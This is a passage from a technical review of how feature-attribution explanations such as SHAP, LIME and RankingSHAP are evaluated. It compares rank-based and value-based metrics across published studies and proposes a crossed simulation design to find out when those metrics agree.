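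The largest shift came from a dataset in which the common class was 70 times as large as the rare one. Undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the size of the training sets, about 50 records, because a forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had a gap of 0.397. But drawing a balanced sample is itself undersampling, so this control cannot separate the two causes. A model trained as if a 1.4% outcome occurred 50% of the time would have a gap of about this size even with more training data.

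Liu also compared SHAP attributions before and after SMOTE, for boosted trees on the German credit data. The two rankings of 48 features by average absolute SHAP value had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and the top features' attributions stayed roughly the same size. This was a mild test, since 30% of the records were already in the rare class. A full shift to 50% would raise the slope of the probability curve by only about a fifth, from 0.21 to 0.25. Liu did not test undersampling or the more imbalanced datasets, where attribution sizes should change much more. Holmin (2026), in a master's thesis on SMOTE, found that the distortion of attributions depends mostly on the degree of oversampling.

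Other ways of preparing the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaces numerical features with bands, such as exact ages with age groups, and compares the explanations. With Kernel SHAP, attribution sizes changed by up to 59 times the explainer's sampling noise, but the median Spearman correlation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features were always the same. According to the paper, reporting stability as a single rank correlation can hide the change entirely. The multiple of 59 is hard to interpret alone, though, because 59 times a very small amount of noise can still be small.

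#### When the order changes too

The formula for the odds assumes that the model learns the same relationships after the treatment. Undersampling discards data, which makes every attribution noisier. SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like, because its synthetic records lie between real ones. Liu found that reversing the shift with the formula did not repair the probabilities of models trained with SMOTE, and suggests that this change to the rare class is the reason.

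Imbalance can also disturb the order on its own when features are collinear. Caraker and colleagues trained 30 models on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features and counted the pairs within a group whose order was unstable across models. With balanced classes, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable. With three common records for every rare one, 19 were unstable, and with five, all 20 were. They attribute this to the small rare class giving the model less information, so that more ways of using the features fit the data almost equally well. In data like these, a treatment's score on a rank-based measure would depend partly on chance.

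### Explanations of search results

In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) also scored explanations against a reference, but for models that rank documents for a search query. They presented a later version at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR in 2025.

SHAP explains a single number, but ranking models produce a list. RankingSHAP therefore hides the same features in every document, has the model rank the documents again, and computes Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings. It then divides this number among the features as SHAP would divide a prediction. A feature gets a high attribution if the order of the documents depends on it.

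A feature's effect on the order of documents can differ greatly from its effect on each document's score. In one constructed example, a model ranks job candidates who all meet the minimum requirements. Meeting them is essential to a high score, but it cannot affect the order of these candidates. RankingSHAP correctly gives this feature an attribution near zero, while ordinary SHAP gives it a high one.

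For real search data, the exact attributions would take too long to compute, so Heuss and colleagues estimated them using 65,536 samples of hidden features and replacement values for each explanation. They checked that repeated runs gave similar results, then measured each explainer's distance from these estimates by footrule and by L1, averaged over features. MQ2008 has 46 features and MSLR-10k has 136. Lower values are better in every column.

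| Explainer | MQ2008, footrule | MQ2008, L1 | MSLR-10k, footrule | MSLR-10k, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 26.4 | 0.0001 |
| PointwiseSHAP | 8.4 | 0.0060 | 33.3 | 0.1746 |
| RankLIME, mean | 9.1 | 0.0026 | 36.8 | 0.0005 |
| RankLIME, maximum | 10.8 | 0.0017 | 39.4 | 0.0005 |
| PointwiseLIME | 13.7 | 0.0031 | 33.7 | 0.1463 |
| Random scores | 15.3 | 0.0029 | 45.3 | 0.0005 |

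RankLIME is a version of LIME for ranked lists. The two pointwise methods explain the scores of the top five documents separately and average the results. The full comparison also includes methods that pick features one at a time.

RankingSHAP ranks first on both measures, as expected, because the reference is a more careful estimate of the same quantity. The other explainers rank differently on the two measures. PointwiseSHAP is second by footrule on both datasets, but by L1 it is second to last on MQ2008 and last on MSLR-10k, behind random scores both times. Random scores are last by footrule on both datasets but in the top half by L1.

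Without RankingSHAP, the Spearman correlation between the two orderings of the remaining methods is −0.02 on MQ2008 and −0.67 on MSLR-10k. The MSLR-10k figure is approximate because three of the L1 distances on that dataset are equal after rounding.

Much of this is due to a difference in units, since PointwiseSHAP's attributions are in units of the model's score and the reference attributions are in units of Kendall's tau. The footrule can still reflect that PointwiseSHAP finds many of the right features.

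Small attributions also do well on L1 when most of the reference values are close to zero. An explanation that gave every feature a score of zero would be uninformative, but its L1 distance would equal the average size of the reference attributions. Random scores do well here because Heuss and colleagues normalize them, which keeps them small. It would have been useful to include an all-zero explanation in the comparison and to rescale each explanation before measuring its distance.

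The footrule has the opposite weakness. On MSLR-10k, RankingSHAP's attributions are very close to the reference in size, but its features are on average 26.4 places from their reference ranks, compared with 45.3 for random scores. The three most important features are off by an average of only 0.7 places, so nearly all of the error comes from features further down. Many of these probably have attributions too small for their order to matter.

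Limiting both measures to the top three features doesn't reliably make them agree. The correlation between the two measures' orderings of all the methods, including RankingSHAP, rises from 0.28 to 0.73 on MQ2008 but stays about zero on MSLR-10k.

### Faults that only a reference can show

A correlation between two metrics cannot show which one is wrong when they disagree, or whether they are right when they agree, since both may miss the same error. If Chatterjee and colleagues had known the correct attributions for their applicants, they could have checked whether an explanation that scored well on one faithfulness metric and badly on the other had the wrong order, the wrong relative spacing or the wrong scale.

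The balanced default model has this kind of error. Its SHAP values accurately describe the model, so deletion and infidelity would not show that the attributions are eight times too large for the real population. The error is in the model's probabilities, and finding it requires a reference from outside the model.

For the same reason, an explanation can differ from such a reference and still describe the model correctly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests explainers on simulated tabular data, derives its reference attributions from the rule that generated the data. It leaves out inputs the model misclassifies, because the model may have used different features for them. If these inputs were included, an explanation that correctly identified those features would be scored as wrong.

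The paper scores explainers by their Spearman correlation with the reference and by noise feature mass, the share of attribution given to features that have no effect. Its own explainer ranks first on both measures on every dataset. Noise feature mass uses attribution values but, like cosine similarity, does not depend on their overall scale, so the agreement between the two measures is consistent with Kara's results.

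An explanation can still score well on one of the two measures and less well on the other. Suppose that only five of 20 features matter, so the other 15 tie at zero in the reference. An explainer puts the five in the right order and gives the rest tiny, unequal attributions. The explanation's noise feature mass is close to zero, which is nearly perfect, but its Spearman correlation with the reference is only 0.76, the highest possible for an explanation without ties.

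## How agreement between metrics varies across datasets and models

For complexity and stability, Chatterjee and colleagues found weaker agreement on PAKDD2010 than on their other two credit datasets, but three datasets and one type of model are too few to show why. Larger studies have correlated explanation metrics over many datasets, models and explainers. Few were designed to compare rank-based with value-based metrics, which makes much of their evidence on that question indirect.

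### Predictors built from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's predictions. For SHAP, they average each feature's attributions for many training inputs within 20 ranges of the feature's value, which gives a curve of the feature's effect. For a new input, they read one value off each curve and add the values. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that these sums reproduce. They treat LIME the same way and also score partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, which produce such curves directly.

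The experiment covered 13 real tabular datasets, four types of model (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) and 20 random splits of each dataset. Each combination of dataset, model type and split is a cell, giving 1,040 cells. Five established metrics were also computed in every cell, on 200 inputs and with fixed settings. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with R². For the pooled figure, the scores from all cells are ranked together. For the within-cell figure, the four explainers are ranked within each cell, and the resulting correlations are averaged across cells.

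| Metric | Settings | Pooled | Within cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 50 random perturbations of 0.2 standard deviations | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 50 random groups of 30% of the features, replaced by their averages | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 20 perturbations within 0.1 standard deviations | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Entropy | None | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Gini coefficient | None | 0.19 | 0.01 |

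R² and the other five metrics are all value-based, so the table does not test ranks against values. It does provide a benchmark. Within cells, R² agrees with two other value-based faithfulness metrics only at 0.43 and 0.45, so a rank-based metric with a correlation of that size would be no worse than its value-based rivals. (Selbæk and Hammer interpret the 0.43 as agreement. Since low infidelity is good, this requires reversed scores, which the paper does not mention.)

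In the credit tests, pooling could make two metrics appear to agree more than they did. For infidelity, pooling seems to have made agreement look weaker than it was, probably because infidelity squares errors in the units of the model's output, and the outputs in these datasets include both probabilities and quantities such as the strength of concrete. An error of 2 units of strength counts as 4, while an error of 0.1 in a probability counts as 0.01, so pooled scores mostly reflect which dataset an explanation came from.

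Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether each metric scored the original better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time and R² 97%. Infidelity usually scored the original better when the damage was added noise, but did so only 35% of the time when the values along each feature's curve were shuffled. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, and they argue that infidelity mostly tests size. Entropy and the Gini coefficient scored the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time, because noise tends to inflate a few features, which concentrates the explanation. High agreement with entropy would therefore not show that a metric can identify a good explanation. NRC would be the same for both versions unless the noise created or removed ties.

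### Faithfulness by value and by order on 32 datasets

Pereira and colleagues measured faithfulness with a value-based metric, Faithfulness Estimate, and an order-based metric, Selectivity. Faithfulness Estimate correlates attributions with the changes in output when features are perturbed, and Selectivity is a form of deletion. They used LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation to explain logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.

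The study's published averages allow a comparison of the two metrics, though it did not correlate them. It divided the results into 20 groups by the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) and by whether all three models were right or all wrong about the input.

| | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which feature ablation came first | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Groups in which Kernel SHAP beat LIME | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
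| Gap between the best and worst explainer | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.001 to 0.041 |

The metrics disagree about LIME and Kernel SHAP in 13 of the 20 groups. This matters less than the count suggests, because the differences in Selectivity are so small that much of their order could be noise. Feature ablation leads on Faithfulness Estimate partly because, as Pereira and colleagues note, the explainer and the metric perturb features in similar ways.

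The differences in Selectivity may be small because these datasets have many features, 93 on average. If the output barely changes after the top few features are removed, the later steps are nearly the same for every explainer and dilute the differences between them.

All five of their metrics rose with the number of features, entropy most strongly, which creates another problem for pooling across datasets. Without ties, NRC depends only on the number of features, so its correlation with entropy over these 32 datasets would be about 0.7, even though it would have the same value for every explanation of the same dataset.

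Pereira and colleagues chose three types of model to see whether the metrics behaved differently for each, but they report results by F1 score rather than by type. More accurate models tended to have more complex and more sensitive explanations. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets, especially in their number of features, explain this better than accuracy does.

### Correlations within each explainer

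Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, avoided mixing explainers by computing a separate correlation for each one. They used a single neural network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their value-based metric is the Pearson correlation between the attributions of 100 randomly chosen pixels and the drops in output when each is replaced. Their order-based metric, AOPC, replaces the 100 top-ranked pixels cumulatively and averages the drop. The Spearman correlations between the two metrics were:

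| Explainer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.34 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.24 |
| Edge detection (a control that ignores the model) | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 |
| SHAP | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same metrics, model and images, so the difference in correlation, from 0.34 to zero, comes from the choice of explainer alone. It is harder to interpret why all five correlations are low, because the metrics differ in how they remove pixels as well as in how they use attribution values. Two versions of AOPC that differed only in whether they filled the removed pixels with random colors or the average color had a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.77.

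*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* extended this method to eight image datasets, averaging the correlations over explainers. Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations. An appendix applied the same method to four tabular datasets (Adult, DNA, Satimage and Spambase), with the same neural network design for each. The correlations between metrics varied strongly across these datasets. This is good evidence that changing the data can change agreement even when the explainers and the type of model stay the same.

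The study also suggests that the number of classes may matter for some metrics. One metric counts how many features must be removed before the predicted class changes. With two classes, a blank input has about an even chance of getting the original prediction, so the class may never change. If it doesn't, every explainer gets the same score, and the metric cannot agree with any other metric.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, report better agreement. They applied 13 explainers and 17 metrics to document-processing models and found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics and among several complexity metrics. They judged the infidelity and monotonicity metrics unreliable. Their correlations pool explanations from different sources, so they are not directly comparable with those of Tomsett and colleagues.

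#### Krippendorff's alpha

A metric may also disagree with itself, ranking SHAP above LIME for one image and below it for the next. Both image studies measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether different raters give similar ratings. Each image acts as a rater that ranks the explainers:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. If there are many images and no ties, alpha nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings for each pair of images.

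Tomsett and colleagues found alphas between 0.04 and 0.18 for the value-based metric. For AOPC, alpha was at most 0.48 when the rankings included edge detection, which usually came last, and at most 0.37 without it. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, most metrics were most consistent on the two datasets with the smallest images, but there was no clear difference between medium and large images.

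A low alpha can come from an accurate metric as well as a noisy one, because one explainer may really be better for some images and worse for others.

### How noise limits agreement

Many metrics use random perturbations, so running them again gives a different score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to this noise. If the errors of two metrics are independent, the standard attenuation formula gives the correlation that one can expect to observe:

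$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

where rel<sub>*x*</sub> and rel<sub>*y*</sub> are the reliabilities. The formula applies to Pearson correlation and is approximate for Spearman's. Even if two metrics measure exactly the same thing, their observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root term. A metric that is all noise has a reliability of 0 and an expected correlation of 0 with everything.

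Selbæk and Hammer computed faithfulness correlation with 50 random groups of features. A correlation computed from 50 groups has a standard error of about 0.14 when its true value is near zero. If the true scores of different explanations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the metric's reliability is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.14²), or about 0.66. If the metric's true correlation with deletion is 0.9, and deletion has no random component, the observed correlation will then be about 0.73.

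If the explanations on another dataset differed less in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability would fall to about 0.33 and the observed correlation to about 0.52, even though the two metrics were as closely related as before. Such a drop could explain part of the lower stability correlation on PAKDD2010, where each rank-based score came from a single noisy copy of the data.

The reliability in this formula should be estimated by repeating the metric on the same explanation. Alpha is unsuitable because it also reflects real differences between images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeated Sensitivity-n, which is faithfulness correlation with groups of *n* pixels, 100 times for 256 images. Noise made up a much larger share of the variation when the groups consisted of single pixels than when they consisted of whole image segments, especially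 for large images. The number of features can therefore limit agreement between metrics through noise alone.

### Equally accurate models

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested both the order and the size of feature attributions across many models of the same data. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that predict about equally well but may use the features differently. Spieker et al. trained 85 models per dataset and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for California house prices and 27 for wine quality.

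For 50 inputs per model, each feature was increased by the same amount, and the size of the resulting change in the prediction was recorded. The rank-based test computed the Spearman correlation between these changes and the absolute attributions. The value-based test checked whether the ratio of the top two features' attributions was close to the ratio of their prediction changes.

| Dataset and explainer | Spearman's correlation | Failed the ratio test |
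|---|---|---|
| House prices, LIME | 0.71 | 33% |
| House prices, SHAP | 0.63 | 51% |
| Wine, LIME | 0.31 | 69% |
| Wine, SHAP | 0.29 | 70% |

Both tests put the four rows in the same order. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of four items would match one time in 24 and the wine rows are nearly tied. Attributions can also be in a fairly good order when their sizes are inaccurate. For example, half the inputs failed the ratio test for SHAP on house prices.

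A correct explanation can fail the test. Suppose a linear model gives one feature a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, and the input is 0.1 above average on the first and 3 above average on the second. The SHAP values are 0.2 and 3. Raising the first feature moves the prediction twice as far as raising the second by the same amount, so exact SHAP values fail on both order and size. The test measures the model's slope, while SHAP also accounts for how far the feature's value is from average.

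For SHAP, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 over the 16 house-price models and from 0.20 to 0.35 over the 27 wine models. The correlation therefore depended more on the dataset than on which accurate model was explained. Spieker and colleagues attribute the lower wine results to the wine data's eleven correlated chemical features. But the wine data also has fewer records and more features than the housing data, and two datasets are too few to separate these possible causes.

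The accuracy threshold also removed most types of model, leaving only boosted models for house prices and boosted or averaged collections of trees for wine. LIME would have hidden some differences between these models anyway, since its top feature was the same for at least 97% of pairs of models, compared with about 90% for SHAP.

### Evidence for each condition

Selbæk and Hammer's simulated data comes closest to separating the effects of correlated features from those of model type. They generated eight features with a chosen correlation and trained all four model types on them. They then measured how much R² for partial dependence plots improved when they multiplied each feature's curve by its own best constant, which corrects errors in the size of effects but not in the shape of the curves.

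| Correlation between features | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

When features were uncorrelated, the correction barely improved the results, and it made them slightly worse for random forests. Errors in magnitude therefore grow with correlation, and much faster for some models than for others. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this happens because partial dependence plots use combinations of features that rarely occur in correlated data, and neural networks can give extreme predictions for these combinations while trees cannot. They did not test this explanation. Such errors would affect a value-based metric, but they would affect a rank-based one only if they differed enough between features to change the features'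 order.

LIME has a similar problem on real data. The correction raised its R² from 0.54 to 0.76 but raised SHAP's by only about 0.03, because LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients. Shrinking them all equally would not change the ranking.

The state of the evidence on agreement between rank-based and value-based metrics is as follows:

| Condition | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Indirect | It changes the metrics' values and noise, but no study here varied it alone and measured agreement |
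| Sparsity | Missing | Constructed examples show that many near-zero attributions can cause disagreement, but none of these studies groups its correlations by sparsity |
| Correlated features | Indirect | They change the size of effects in simulations, and collinearity makes rankings unstable when models are retrained |
| Model type | Indirect | It changes how much correlated features distort explanations, but correlations between metrics by model type are lacking |
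| Choice of explainers | Direct, for images | The correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 with everything else fixed |

The credit tests and the four tabular datasets in the image study also provide direct evidence that agreement between metrics varies with the dataset, but neither shows which property of the data is responsible.

### A test that would separate the conditions

Separating these conditions requires a crossed design, in which every kind of dataset appears with every model and every explainer. Simulated data could provide this by varying the number of features (10, 30 or 100), the share of features that affect the outcome (20% or 80%), and the correlation between features (0, 0.3 or 0.6). This gives 18 kinds of dataset, or 216 combinations with four types of model and three explainers (SHAP, LIME and Anchor).

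Each pair of metrics should differ only in its use of ranks:

- For faithfulness, both versions would use the same single-feature removals and correlate the effects with either the absolute attributions or the reciprocal ranks.
- For stability, they would compare the same two explanations by distance, after scaling, and by Spearman's correlation.
- For complexity, they would compare entropy with NRC under a stated rule for ties.

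In each cell, one would compute the Spearman correlation between the two versions over at least 200 inputs. With 200 inputs, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.69, and averaging over cells and repeated draws of the data would narrow the interval. Because each cell contains one explainer, the pooling problem in the credit tests would not arise. The same scores would give the sample-level correlation across the three explainers.

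The effect of each condition is the difference in agreement between cells that differ only in that condition. If agreement fell when irrelevant features were added but not when relevant ones were, the likelier cause would be sparsity rather than the number of features. Conditions may also interact. For example, random forests tend to give collinear features similar attributions, so as features become more correlated, agreement on stability should fall faster for random forests than for boosted trees.

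The comparison would need to run every metric twice, with new random perturbations, to measure its reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root term in the attenuation formula would then show whether a drop in agreement was more than noise. The models would also need to be about equally accurate, because otherwise an apparent effect of model type could be an effect of accuracy. A threshold like that of Spieker and colleagues would do this, but all four model types must be able to learn the simulated outcome, or the threshold would leave parts of the grid without models.

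Real datasets cannot fill such a grid, because those with many features also tend to differ from those with few in sparsity, correlation and size. Real datasets could still serve as a check on the simulated results. Each should count once, as in Selbæk and Hammer's main comparisons, because repeated splits of the same data share most of their training records.
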